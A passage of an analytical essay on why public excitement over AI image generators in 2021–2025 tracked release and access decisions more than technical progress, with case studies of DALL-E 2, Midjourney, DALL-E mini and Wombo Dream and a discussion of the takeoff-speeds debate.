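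The scene was lively but fairly technical. *The Life-Cycle of AI Art Techniques* (Hertzmann, 2021) describes how researchers publish code along with a paper, often with no thought of art, and artists who can program start experimenting with it, sometimes within days. They share the results on Twitter, and some later exhibit their work. Eventually so many people have used the tool that its style becomes predictable. By March 2021, Hertzmann was tired of much of the art made with older generators, but pointed out that most of the world had not seen any of it.

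This cycle depends on researchers releasing their code. In May 2022 Hertzmann added a note that the companies behind newer tools, including DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, were keeping them proprietary and limiting access. Artists who were used to getting new techniques almost at once now had to wait for invitations.

### DALL-E 2, from a few hundred users to 1.5 million

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a small group when it announced the system in April 2022. Everyone else could look at examples and join a waitlist. The Decoder's *OpenAI DALL-E 2 puts the Art in Artificial Intelligence* reported at the time that OpenAI planned a full launch for the summer.

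Accounts of the first group's size differ. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) puts it at 200 "artists, researchers, and trusted users". Analytics India Magazine reported a limit of 400, made up of 200 OpenAI employees, 165 "company friends", ten creatives and a few researchers. The friends included board members, some Microsoft employees, and friends and relatives of staff. Both figures can be right if OpenAI's 200 excludes employees. In that case, only about 35 of the first places went to people without a personal or business connection to the company.

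OpenAI said it kept the group small so that people could review the pictures and study possible misuse. Computing power was also a constraint. Michigan Public (2022), carrying a report by the US broadcaster NPR, said that early users could make 50 images a day, a limit meant to reduce the strain on OpenAI's servers. (The limit may have applied to prompts, each of which returned several pictures. The same report describes OpenAI's later allowance of 50 prompts as 50 images.)

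On May 18 OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from the waitlist. Jang (2022) wrote in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had already made over 3 million images. OpenAI's systems or users had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or shared images as possible violations of its rules. Human reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those, or fewer than 15 per 100,000 such images, though these first users were hardly typical of the public. OpenAI asked them not to share realistic pictures that included faces.

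Far fewer people had access than wanted it. A spokeswoman told Platformer, for *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*, that the number of people with access was in the "low thousands". At 1,000 a week, OpenAI would have added no more than 9,000 people by July 20.

That day, OpenAI announced it would invite 1 million people from the waitlist "over the coming weeks". At the earlier rate, this would have taken about 19 years. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) credits the research preview with helping to make the expansion possible. OpenAI had made its filters more accurate, blocked attempts to depict public figures, and changed how the system handled prompts like "CEO" so that its pictures showed more diverse people.

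OpenAI also began to charge. New users got 50 free prompts in their first month and 15 each month after that, and could buy 115 more for $15, or about 13 cents each. *A.I.-Generated Art* (Schultz, 2022) quotes a user who called DALL-E 2 a toy at the price of a professional tool, and who needed 10 to 20 attempts to get close to the picture they wanted. At that rate, a usable image would cost between $1.30 and $2.61.

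OpenAI removed the waitlist on September 28, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) confirms. By then more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day. That is a little more than one image per person, and each prompt returned four, so most of these users probably made none on a typical day. The number of users had still grown more than a hundredfold in ten weeks.

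Some of these dates appear differently elsewhere because the timeline in OpenAI's September post now lists every event before September 2022 one month early. It puts the 1,000-a-week phase in April and the million invitations in June, but the announcements are dated May 18 and July 20. It also puts the first DALL-E in December 2020. An archived copy of the post (OpenAI, 2022) gives months that match the dated announcements, so the error was probably introduced when OpenAI later changed its website.

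### Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google

Midjourney opened its previously closed beta to everyone in mid-July, about eleven weeks before OpenAI dropped the waitlist for DALL-E 2. VICE's *Inside Midjourney, The Generative Art AI That Rivals DALL-E* quotes a message that chief executive David Holz posted on Discord on the night of Monday, July 11: "We don't know if our servers are ready, but we're ready to find out." Holz had planned to admit everyone for a 24-hour test, but by Wednesday the company had made the change permanent.

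VICE's mid-July date for Midjourney's open beta is the most reliable because it comes from Holz's own message, and VentureBeat also gives mid-July. Two other reports differ slightly. The Decoder's *Midjourney* linked the open beta to a new version of the model that arrived late in the month. On July 21 Schultz wrote that Midjourney and DALL-E 2 both still had long waiting lists, but Schultz had joined Midjourney's list weeks earlier, had just found an invitation, and may not have known that Midjourney no longer required one.

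Midjourney was easy to try. Users joined its Discord server, typed a command and a prompt, and watched four pictures take shape in the chat. The first 25 or so prompts were free. After that, $10 a month bought about 200 images and $30 bought unlimited use. VICE found few safeguards apart from a list of blocked words, whereas OpenAI had spent months on its filters before expanding access.

Stability AI went further by releasing Stable Diffusion for anyone to download on August 22, after a beta test that Schultz had joined by August 12. People with a suitable graphics card could then run it at home without a waitlist or a charge per picture. They could also modify it and build it into other software. OpenAI had refused to release the full GLIDE this way eight months earlier.

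Google, by contrast, published papers and sample pictures for Imagen and Parti but withheld the models, citing the risk of misuse and the social biases in training data from the web. Parti had the best FID of the systems compared earlier, including DALL-E 2. By that measure at least, the public still had no access to the best existing system at the end of 2022, even though other systems had become available that summer and fall.

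## How delayed release can make steady progress look sudden

A small model shows when a delayed release produces a visibility shock. Suppose one number captures picture quality. Let $E(t)$ be the quality of the best existing system at time $t$, and let $V(t)$ be the quality of the best system that anyone has released by then. $V$ can never be higher than $E$. When a company releases a system of quality $q$ that beats everything already public, $V$ rises at once by

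$$\text{jump} = q - V_{\text{before}}$$

While the newest systems stay private, $E$ keeps rising and $V$ stays flat. When they are released, $V$ jumps by all the progress that has built up.

A delay alone doesn't cause a jump. Suppose $E$ rises by 10 points a month, and consider three release policies:

- **Constant delay.** A company releases a system every month, each one a year old. $V$ also rises by 10 points a month, always 120 points behind $E$, and the public sees steady progress.
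- **A long gap.** The public has the newest system, but the company then releases nothing for a year. When it releases its latest system, $V$ jumps by 120 points in a day.
- **A shorter delay.** A company that has been releasing systems a year late suddenly cuts the delay to four months. $V$ jumps by 80 points.

$V$ stays flat only if every strong laboratory withholds its systems, because a single open rival would raise it. Free notebooks such as VQGAN-CLIP raised it somewhat in 2021. Each person also has their own $V$, the best system they know about. DALL-E 2 was a bigger jump for people who had seen nothing since DALL-E's samples of January 2021 than for people who had spent a year making pictures in notebooks.

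### A worked example

To put DALL-E, GLIDE and DALL-E 2 on one scale, we can convert the preference rates from OpenAI's tests into ratings like those of chess players. If judges prefer one system to another in a share $p$ of comparisons, its lead is

$$\text{lead} = 400 \times \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

A preference rate of 50% gives a lead of 0, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

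If DALL-E's photorealism is set at 0 points, GLIDE's 87% win rate against it puts GLIDE at 330, and DALL-E 2's 88.8% win rate against it puts DALL-E 2 at 360. But DALL-E 2 won only 48.9% of direct comparisons with GLIDE, which puts it about 8 points below GLIDE, at 322.

Now compare someone who read OpenAI's papers with someone who saw only its public showcases for DALL-E and DALL-E 2.

| Date | Best system known to the reader of papers | Best system known to the showcase viewer |
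|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021 | 330 | 0 |
| April 2022 | 330 to 360 | 322 to 360 |

The reader learned almost nothing new about photorealism in April 2022. The viewer saw the whole rise that day.

These numbers are illustrative and less certain than they look. The formula assumes that leads add up, but DALL-E 2 is 30 points above GLIDE by one calculation and 8 below by another. Chance could explain the mismatch, since with 1,000 comparisons GLIDE's 330 is uncertain by about 30 points either way. Ratings are very sensitive near the top of the range, where raising a win rate from 87% to 88.8% adds 30 points, compared with only about 12 for going from 50% to 51.8%. Test conditions matter even more. When Nichol and colleagues blurred GLIDE's pictures to match DALL-E's, GLIDE won 66% of comparisons, a lead of only 115 points.

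Ratings also have no fixed zero. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which rates current systems from public votes, scored OpenAI's GPT Image 2 at 1339 in one 2026 snapshot and 1171 in another. Only the gaps between scores in the same snapshot are meaningful, and nobody knows how large a gap has to be to astonish people.

The example shows that a rise completed by December 2021 could look as if it happened the following April, but it doesn't show that progress was steady. People who read the papers also saw a sudden rise, in December, because papers come out on particular days. If quality had risen evenly from January to December, it would have gained 30 points a month, but OpenAI has published no measurements from those months.

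### What each explanation predicts

In the model, a capability shock is a jump in $E$, and a visibility shock is a jump in $V$ while $E$ rises smoothly. If people become interested only once quality passes a threshold, interest can jump even though $E$ and $V$ both rise smoothly.

| | When excitement rises | Weak tools that anyone can use | People who follow the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability shock** | Soon after a large technical advance | Gain little, because they lack the new ability | The advance surprises them, before the public hears of it |
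| **Visibility shock** | When a company shows or opens a system | Draw crowds if people can get nothing better | The quality does not surprise them, though the public reaction may |
| **Quality threshold** | When the first accessible tool becomes good enough | Stay niche below the threshold and draw crowds above it | The quality looks like ordinary progress, and the demand surprises them |

When a company opens access to a tool that is already good enough, timing can't distinguish a visibility shock from a threshold, because both predict excitement on opening day. Tools released while they are still weak provide better evidence. If a free tool attracts few people for a year and a slightly better one then attracts millions, access was not the main obstacle.

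The reactions of people who follow the research help identify a capability shock. They already have a rough idea of $E$, so a public release alone should not change their view of what is possible. This test works only if they have read the papers, which an expert in a neighboring field may not have done.

A threshold also requires many people to have similar standards, because if standards vary widely, a smoothly improving tool gains users gradually unless people copy one another. A speaker on the OpenAI Podcast episode *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025) described usefulness as a spectrum, with no single level at which a model becomes useful for everyone. That makes a sharp threshold less plausible for general chatbots. Image generators may differ, because a picture good enough to amuse one person can quickly reach many others.

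### GPT-4o's image generator

OpenAI later showed another image generator long before releasing it to the public. On May 13, 2024, it announced GPT-4o, a model that accepts and produces text, sound and images. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* explained that users could at first send text and images but receive only text.

The announcement did include pictures the model had made. The Decoder (2024) described images of a robot typing diary entries, with the story written on the page, and then tearing the page up. Another robot, Geary, appeared in several scenes, including playing baseball and programming. Willison (2024) also pointed out the image samples in a note that day, after discussing the model's voice and speed.

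OpenAI opened the image generator to ChatGPT users on March 25, 2025, more than ten months later. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) advertised accurate lettering, the ability to work from users' pictures, and control over 10 to 20 objects in a scene, where other systems struggled with 5 to 8.

Public use surged once people had access. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT gained a million sign-ups in one hour the following Monday, amid a craze for pictures in the style of the animator Hayao Miyazaki. In 2022, ChatGPT had taken five days to reach its first million users. OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) reports that more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in the first week. That is about 100 million images a day, or fifty times DALL-E 2's daily output in September 2022.

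*Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (Orosz, 2025) reports that 100 million new users signed up in the first week and that the load was far higher than OpenAI had prepared for. Willison (2025) quotes from Orosz's interview that most of the engineering teams at first assumed the metrics were wrong. Within days, OpenAI had to withdraw the feature from ChatGPT's free tier, according to DeepLearning.AI's news digest *Gemini 2.5 Pro takes the top spot on key benchmarks*. OpenAI's staff already knew what the generator could do, so their surprise was at the demand. That fits a visibility shock or a threshold better than a capability shock.

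DeepLearning.AI's *New Image Generator for OpenAI API* reports that the generator also quickly took first place in the Artificial Analysis Image Arena. *Image Generators in the Arena* explains that members of the public use the site to compare pictures from two randomly chosen systems.

GPT-4o's lead was modest compared with the reaction. Rapidata, a company that collects human ratings, put GPT-4o at 1223 on one scale and FLUX.1 pro, a leading older system, at 1115. If that scale uses the formula above, people would prefer GPT-4o about 65% of the time. On Rapidata's separate Elo score, the gap is only 33 points, which implies about 55%. By comparison, DALL-E 2 had beaten the first DALL-E 89% of the time.

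ChatGPT users saw a bigger improvement than these figures suggest, because the app had previously used DALL-E 3, which several rivals had overtaken. *K-Sort Eval* (2026) reproduces a September 2025 ranking, based on human votes, in which GPT-4o scored 30.86, second-placed FLUX-1.1-pro 29.52 and DALL-E 3 28.27. Each score is a system's estimated rating minus three times its uncertainty, not a number of Elo points. GPT-4o's lead over DALL-E 3 was nearly twice its lead over FLUX-1.1-pro. Someone who made pictures only in ChatGPT had a lower private $V$ than someone who tried every new generator.

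OpenAI's lead also didn't last. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), published that August by developers at the Chinese company Alibaba, placed their own system more than 30 points ahead of OpenAI's, with Google's Imagen 4 Ultra another 30 points higher. The scores came from a voting site the Qwen developers built themselves, and *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) warns that developers who run their own comparisons may introduce selection bias. Still, the result makes it unlikely that OpenAI's system was years ahead of its field.

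The largest recorded lead came in 2026, not during the rush of 2025. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) reports that GPT Image 2, which OpenAI released in April 2026, led the leaderboard of another voting site, Arena, by over 240 points, the largest gap in its history. With a gap that size, people prefer the leader to the runner-up about 80% of the time. (In the Artificial Analysis snapshot that gave GPT Image 2 a score of 1339, it led by only 74 points, which means people preferred it about 60% of the time.) Large steps in the best usable system do happen, but not necessarily when the most people rush to use it.

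The GPT-4o case supports the release model but doesn't prove it. Nobody outside OpenAI could test the image generator in May 2024, and OpenAI chose the samples. The company credits some of the final quality to "aggressive post-training", meaning further training after the main run, but did not say when it did this, so $E$ could have risen a great deal during the ten months.

The release also benefited from ChatGPT's huge existing audience. People could also upload a photograph of themselves and have it redrawn, an ability that a vote on pictures made from written prompts doesn't measure. If that ability made the tool fun, crossing a threshold explains some of the rush.

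### Researchers who were surprised too

Some people who read the papers also felt a leap in 2022, which they should not have if earlier progress had simply become more visible to the public. Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in an October 2022 blog post that the jump from diffusion seemed discontinuous. Irpan expected diffusion to matter as much to the field as ResNet, a 2015 network design that became a standard tool.

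But Irpan's explanation suggests the advance came in 2021. Irpan describes classifier-free guidance, a technique that exaggerates the caption's influence, as the key to the better pictures, and GLIDE already used it in December 2021. Irpan also tells readers to assume that a model existed at least a month before its paper, and often longer. The post is good evidence that an expert saw a real technical leap, but it only weakly supports dating that leap to the spring of 2022.

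The post also contains parts of the other two explanations. Irpan wrote that machine learning was "crossing some key quality thresholds". Irpan, who could already see the research on new diffusion systems for sound, video and 3D objects, also forecast a visibility shock, predicting that these systems would reach the wider public in a year or two and that people would not be ready.

The developers were surprised as well. Aditya Ramesh, who co-invented DALL-E 2, told VentureBeat (2023) that when a colleague, Alex Nichol, first tried classifier-free guidance, "none of us were expecting such a drastic improvement". This happened during the work on GLIDE, before the GLIDE paper came out. Ramesh had expected DALL-E 2 to be just an update to DALL-E, and was surprised that people were already starting to find it useful.

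Researchers outside OpenAI disagreed about how foreseeable the advance was. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told VentureBeat that diffusion was a breakthrough most people in the area "did not see". Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, thought it had been clear for years that this was coming. He recalled telling a journalist in 2016 that within a few years people would be able to describe any image and have AI produce it.

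All of these recollections date from early 2023, when the outcome was already known. Mitchell's is the most interesting for the release model because it ties the breakthrough to DALL-E 2's release, although the GLIDE paper had shown what diffusion could do four months earlier. Specialists can't read everything, so some may have learned how good the method was from DALL-E 2, as the public did. But Mitchell may have meant only that few people had predicted diffusion's success.

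Ramesh's account is the strongest evidence here for a capability shock because it describes an abrupt improvement inside the laboratory. The size of that improvement is less certain. GLIDE was only about a year ahead of trend by the earlier FID estimate, though that is enough to surprise a researcher.

### The argument over continuous progress

People who study the future of AI have a similar disagreement about whether it will change the world gradually or abruptly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that a slightly worse AI will probably come before an extremely powerful one, so AI will already be changing the world a great deal when the most powerful systems arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a much more abrupt change, answered the essay line by line in an edited chat log, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

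Yudkowsky objects that a claim of continuity can be true but useless, because some step in any process will be "continuous on some level" and people can always find it afterwards. The first nuclear reactor to become critical was almost critical an hour before, but earlier reactors had produced little useful power. AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, added only a little to existing AI technology but broke the trend in playing strength.

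Yudkowsky disputes the assumption that smooth progress in technology must produce smooth progress in ability, and then in effects on the world. For example, an earlier company with 95% of the ideas behind Amazon would not necessarily have had 10% of its value.

According to a comment on *Continuity Assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observers sometimes don't know which quantity to watch, so an event surprises them, and they only later find the measure that makes it look continuous.

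Yudkowsky's argument is a fair warning about 2022. FID moved almost exactly on trend from GLIDE to DALL-E 2, but hardly anyone who shared the pictures had heard of FID. Researchers had used FID since 2017, though, and OpenAI ran its preference tests before the public reacted, so nobody chose these measures afterwards to make the year look smooth. The argument therefore does little to weaken the claim that picture quality barely moved that spring, but it is a strong reason not to infer from smooth progress in quality that public interest also changed smoothly.

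People who argue that progress is continuous can answer by naming their measure in advance. Christiano's essay does this with a falsifiable prediction about the whole economy, that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Matthew Barnett makes the same argument in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, written in late 2019. He calls progress continuous if it roughly follows past trends and no single project gets far ahead of the others, even if it is fast. GANs produced crude black-and-white faces in 2014 and nearly photographic ones by late 2018. Each paper improved a little on the last and often used more computing power. Barnett expected generated video to follow the same path, starting with short, blurry clips, and said that high-definition video in late 2019 would have broken from the trend.

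One reader objected that rapid gains were to be expected, because faces had only become a research target in 2014 and the number of GAN papers then grew from a few to thousands a year. Barnett replied that the faces were meant to illustrate fast, continuous change, not to serve as evidence that AI in general would develop that way.

Text-to-image generators meet part of Barnett's definition, because no project stayed far ahead for long. Irpan describes Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Imagen as simultaneous developments. It is harder to say whether GLIDE followed the past trend, because that trend was short and uneven.

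Barnett concedes that AlphaGo probably was a discontinuity, and guesses that its developer, DeepMind, had spent far more on Go than anyone else. The discontinuity is disputed, however. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher quoted in the same discussion, pointed out that a 2011 extrapolation by Hiroshi Yamashita had predicted superhuman Go programs within four years and was off by only one year.

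Christiano also argues that usefulness should improve steadily because developers optimize for it, while features that nobody is optimizing can change abruptly. Yudkowsky replies that Christiano assumes a particular relationship between effort and results without showing that AI follows it.

Researchers were working to improve photorealism, caption matching and FID, and those measures show little sudden change in spring 2022. As far as the papers show, nobody was training these systems to be funny or shareable, so by Christiano's reasoning, public enjoyment is something that could jump.

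Neither side is certain. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, an abrupt transition to extremely powerful AI. Even smooth progress can be hard to forecast. If it follows an S-shaped curve, someone who extrapolates from the flat early part will badly underestimate what comes next. Irpan thought in October 2022 that the technology was about a third of the way up such a curve.

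### What public surprise reveals about laboratories

When a new system is released, the public learns that $E$ is at least as high as that system's quality, but not when $E$ reached that level. A laboratory that improved steadily for a year and one that made a breakthrough last week can release identical systems and surprise the public equally.

We also can't use the surprise to put an upper limit on how good laboratories' best systems are, because they may be holding back something better, as Google was with Parti at the end of 2022. We learn no more from a quiet year, because $V$ can stay flat while $E$ climbs.

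ChatGPT shows that a release may shock the public even if it adds little new ability. A speaker on the OpenAI Podcast recalled that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been out for months before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and that ChatGPT scored about the same as GPT-3.5 on tests. The main change was an interface that people could use with less skill at writing prompts.

OpenAI's own staff did not foresee the reaction. The night before the launch, Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions and found only about five of the answers acceptable. According to the podcast, people who build models get used to new abilities so quickly that they struggle to imagine how outsiders will see those abilities. Developers' calm is therefore poor evidence that little has changed, and the public's astonishment does not reliably show that a change is recent.

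Finding out when an ability appeared requires dated evidence from inside the lab that developed it, such as papers, test results for unreleased versions and developers' accounts. The GLIDE paper provides this evidence for OpenAI's image generators.

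## Why weaker but open tools drew different reactions

If access explained the reaction to AI art in 2022, a mediocre tool that anyone could use should have attracted many users as soon as it appeared. Two tools allow a rough test. DALL-E mini, an imitation of DALL-E, went online in July 2021 but drew little notice until it suddenly spread across Twitter in June 2022. Dream, a phone app from the Canadian company Wombo, found a large audience within weeks of its release in November 2021 but drew much less public reaction.

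### How big DALL-E mini became

Boris Dayma, a machine-learning engineer in Houston, built DALL-E mini because OpenAI had not released DALL-E to the public. "Nobody could play with it," he told Rao in *How the author of DALL-E Mini created the ultimate meme maker*. He announced on Twitter that he would build his own version but did nothing for six months. He started when Google and Hugging Face ran a competition offering free computing and expert help, which his team went on to win.

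Brandwatch (2022), a social media tracking company, dates the public demo to July 30, 2021, and finds only a few mentions of it a day before DALL-E 2 appeared in April 2022. By the end of May, the demo was getting about 40 mentions a day. On June 4 a Tumblr user posted some of its pictures, and by June 10 more than 4,600 people were mentioning it. By comparison, 7,600 people posted about DALL-E 2 in the week of its launch.

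The 7,600 figure for DALL-E 2 covers a week, but Brandwatch gives no period for DALL-E mini's 4,600. If the 4,600 is a daily count, like the earlier figure of 40, DALL-E mini drew up to four times as many people on June 10 as DALL-E 2 did on an average day of its launch week. If it is a running total since June 4, DALL-E mini had still drawn fewer people than DALL-E 2 did in its launch week. Brandwatch, which had the full data, concluded that DALL-E mini generated far more interest than OpenAI's announcements. Brandwatch's count for DALL-E mini also misses people who shared its pictures but credited them to DALL-E.

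Server records show the surge too. In Weights & Biases' *The Infrastructure Behind Serving DALL·E Mini*, one of the developers reports about 2,000 requests a minute in early June, or nearly 3 million a day if that rate held. *Text-to-Image Goes Viral*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, reports only around 50,000 images a day. Each request returned nine images, so at the developer's rate the servers would have produced that many in less than three minutes. Some requests failed, and many people must have retried, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. The lower figure may date from before the surge.

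### How it worked and what the upgrade changed

Like the first DALL-E, DALL-E mini predicts a picture as a sequence of tokens. To save time and money, the team started from parts other researchers had already trained. A language network called BART reads the caption and predicts 256 image tokens, each with 16,384 possible values. VQGAN, the generator in the free notebooks of 2021, turns those tokens into a picture 256 pixels wide. The program makes many candidates, and CLIP picks the ones that best match the caption. Unlike VQGAN-CLIP, it doesn't need a long search for each picture.

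The 2021 DALL-E Mini was much smaller than OpenAI's DALL-E. According to *DALL-E Mini Explained*, the team's own Weights & Biases report, it had about 0.4 billion parameters, compared with DALL-E's 12 billion, and was trained on 15 million captioned images rather than 250 million. Training took three days and would have cost less than $200 at normal prices, plus about $1,000 for experiments.

It drew landscapes fairly well, but people, faces and most animals came out badly. Its results also depended on how the prompt was worded. It could draw a logo of an armchair in the shape of an avocado, but produced nothing relevant for "a logo of a computer" until the team asked for an illustration instead.

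In BBC Science Focus' *Dall-E mini*, Dayma said the model made mistakes everywhere because it compressed each picture into such a short sequence. People notice a misplaced eye more readily than a misshapen tree. The team's report also attributes the problem to VQGAN's training data, which included few pictures of people. Twenty hours of extra training did little to fix this.

In spring 2022 Dayma trained a larger model, DALL-E Mega, and kept a public log, Weights & Biases' *DALL·E Mega*, from April 12 to June 9. The layer sizes in the log imply roughly 2.5 billion parameters, about six times as many as before, and Dayma now had 256 processors instead of eight. (Reports of the training data conflict. *Text-to-Image Goes Viral* says 30 million images, while The New Daily (2022) has Dayma putting it at 400 to 500 million pieces of data. They may be describing different versions.)

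Mega still used only 256 tokens per picture, a quarter as many as DALL-E. A larger network can produce better tokens for a complicated prompt, but it can't add detail beyond what the tokens can encode. That would explain why users in June got immediately recognizable scenes in which people had smeared faces.

The developers put Mega into the public demo while it was still training, so the model visitors used kept improving. They had decided to do this by about June 7, but their account doesn't give the date of the switch.

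Even after the upgrade, DALL-E mini scored far below DALL-E 2 in the ratings by Göring and colleagues, which list it under its later name, Craiyon. Its popularity may have made the pictures slightly worse. At one stage, a server made 64 candidate images for a user who arrived alone but only 16 for each user when four arrived together, so CLIP had fewer to choose from.

### Why it took off in June

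Dayma credits the improvements. In Al-Sibai's *The Creator of That Viral Image Generating AI Loves All Your Weird*, he guesses that the model had reached "a certain threshold of quality". He told Rao that it could now handle more complex prompts and draw more people recognizably. In MPR News' *When machine learning meets surrealist art meets Reddit, you get DALL-E mini* (2022), he describes "a viral threshold" that depended on both good enough pictures and a wide enough audience.

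The timing supports his explanation. DALL-E mini had been open to anyone since July 2021, so a change in access can't explain a surge in June 2022. But the model improved that spring, and the improvement was in the 2021 version's weakest area, which the new jokes depended on most.

But Dayma worked this out afterwards. His own test prompts were ones like "the Eiffel Tower on the moon", and he told Rao that without a broader audience he might never have noticed what the model could do. So he did not anticipate the threshold, which weakens AI Impacts' argument that developers will spend heavily to reach a valuable threshold early. His account also doesn't explain why mentions of DALL-E mini grew about a hundredfold in roughly ten days, if Brandwatch's last figure is daily, because a model in training improves over weeks. People copying one another's jokes better explains growth that fast.

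The developers noticed huge spikes in traffic when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 and again when Google presented Imagen. Few people could use DALL-E 2, and Google had not opened Imagen to the public, so many who saw the pictures seem to have looked for a tool they could try. These spikes are the best evidence in the episode that closed systems created demand that an open one then met.

The borrowed name must have helped people find DALL-E mini. Input's *Meet the Twitter curators highlighting DALL-E’s weirdest AI art* even described it as a trimmed-down version of DALL-E 2, even though OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 more than eight months after Dayma's demo went online. In June OpenAI asked him to change the name, and he chose Craiyon. The Decoder's *DALL-E mini becomes Craiyon and hopefully the confusion stops now* said the request came much too late. But the name alone does not explain the tool's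 fame. Dayma told Al-Sibai that about 300 projects used the DALL-E name, and his was the only one to become this famous.

It is also unclear whether a single viral post set off the surge of interest in DALL-E mini. Brandwatch points to the Tumblr post of June 4, which got well over 200 shares that day. Know Your Meme's *DALL-E mini / Craiyon* points to a Twitter thread from the same date, whose pictures of Queen Elizabeth II got 330 likes in three days. Both numbers are small compared with the 36,800 likes for a picture of the detective Columbo as a Nintendo 64 game, posted on June 5. Weights & Biases' *SOLVED*, a guide for people who kept getting the "too much traffic" message, says interest began to grow around May 28. Without the two June 4 posts, another post would probably have had the same effect.

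Know Your Meme also dates DALL-E mini's first release to April 21, 2022, and its upload to Hugging Face to May 17. Those dates are wrong for the original version but could be right for a newer one. If so, users got an upgrade less than three weeks before the surge.

DALL-E mini was also more permissive than its rivals. OpenAI had asked DALL-E 2's first users not to share realistic pictures that included faces. DALL-E mini accepted any prompt, so people could put celebrities and cartoon characters in any scene they liked. People also used it to make racist and violent pictures. Even if OpenAI had admitted everyone in April, its rules would have prohibited some of the uses that made DALL-E mini popular.

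Poor image quality was also an advantage for many of the popular prompts. Know Your Meme lists courtroom sketches, such as Paddington Bear facing murder charges, and footage from trail cameras, which hunters and biologists leave in the woods. People expect trail camera pictures to be murky, so a murky one of Homer Simpson looks right. The Daily Dot wrote that DALL-E's images seemed better but DALL-E mini's suited Twitter's audience more.

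Dayma's team upgraded the demo for everyone in the same few months that OpenAI and Google drew new interest to such pictures. To separate these causes, the team would have had to leave some visitors with the old model and compare how far their pictures spread. Better quality probably made the jokes possible, and DALL-E 2 probably brought in many of the people who first tried them, but how much each contributed is unknown.

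### Dream's large and friendly audience

Wombo already had a hit when it released Dream. Wombo says its first app, which makes a photograph appear to sing, gained more than 74 million users in ten months.

Dream worked the same way as the notebooks that had been free since April 2021. Truuvert's *WOMBO Dream and AI Art with Salman Shahid* reports that the app used CLIP to steer its pictures toward the prompt, and that its generator at launch was VQGAN. With Dream, though, users didn't have to open a page of code. They typed a prompt, chose a style such as "Mystical" or "Steampunk", and watched a picture form in about 20 seconds.

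As a result, many people used the app. *AI Art App* reports over 10 million images soon after the launch and more than a million downloads from Google's app store. The article is unsigned and appears to be a reworded copy of a TechCrunch report, and The Verge's *This AI art app is a glimpse at the future* (2021) gives no total, so the 10 million figure is somewhat uncertain. Crowson and colleagues also put use of the VQGAN-CLIP method on commercial services at over 10 million, but that may be the same number repeated. The figure is plausible, since a million people making ten images each would reach it. Ten million images would be more than three times as many as DALL-E 2's users had made by mid-May 2022.

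People used Dream mostly to illustrate words they already liked. Smith (2021) found in *How to do the AI Painting Song trend on TikTok* that videos under the hashtag #AIPainting had 4.5 million views by December 6, and many of them turned Harry Styles and Taylor Swift songs into pictures. Scientists typed in the titles of their papers. ASBMB Today's *We put the titles of JBC’s most-read articles into an AI art* called the typical result "strange but appealing", although the app never produced a picture for "The extensive and functionally uncharacterized mitochondrial phosphoproteome".

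The coverage was cheerful. The Verge found the app "extremely fun", and a designer quoted in TNW's *This AI app turns your words into striking (and less cursed) fan* (2021) thought it could help any creative person short of inspiration. *AI Art App* suggested that illustrators of Christmas cards and pulp fiction might need to reconsider their careers, but said that artists probably had little to fear.

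### Why Dream caused less of a stir

The most likely reason is the pictures themselves. The Verge described "swirling shapes and incoherent objects". *Dream by Wombo is being used to create tons of AI-powered video* (Mosier, 2022) describes one user's pictures of Mario, Luigi, Wario and Waluigi, which each had the right color and something like a hat but nothing that resembled a face. *Here’s how to use the AI art app that’s trending on TikTok* (Dzafri, 2022) reports that TikTok users made a game of this, showing one another Dream's pictures of celebrities and having people guess who each one was.

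Dream was good enough for decoration and guessing games, since a swirl of color can suit almost any song title. It wasn't good enough for jokes that people who had never used the app would understand and share. An image of Paddington Bear on trial for murder, for example, is funny only if viewers can recognize the bear and the courtroom.

Abstract pictures also posed less of a threat to people who draw for a living. The writer and illustrator Ursula Vernon put a good deal of work into a short comic made with Dream, drawing the characters by hand and using the app for the backgrounds. Vernon told followers that the comic "sort of" succeeded visually, because the messed-up architecture suited a dream sequence, but expected readers to notice eventually that it never showed the same place from two angles.

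Timing may also matter. DALL-E mini's blurry, joking images spread two months after OpenAI had shown sharp pictures made from similar prompts, so anyone who had seen both could see that the technology was improving. Dream's first users had little to compare it with except DALL-E's samples from January 2021.

The contrast is easy to exaggerate, though. Most of the reaction to DALL-E mini was laughter too, and Dayma told Al-Sibai that people had received it positively. Nobody seems to have counted mentions of Dream as Brandwatch did for DALL-E mini. Dream stands out for having so many users but so little fame. Wombo says a TikTok trend in May 2022 raised the app's daily users from hundreds of thousands to millions, which would roughly match DALL-E mini at its busiest. Yet Sophia June, in *TikTok Now Has Its Own AI Image Generator*, credits DALL-E mini with bringing AI art into mainstream internet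 culture that same month, and accounts of the 2022 craze hardly mention Dream.

(The May surge says little about quality. Gizmodo's *Wombo Dream* reports that the app later moved from its original model to diffusion, but not when. Its reviewer thought the change had made the app "far more boring".)

### Was access necessary, and was it enough?

| Tool | Who could use it | Recognizable people and scenes | Reaction |
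|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN-CLIP notebooks, 2021 | Anyone willing to run code | Seldom | A lively but technical following |
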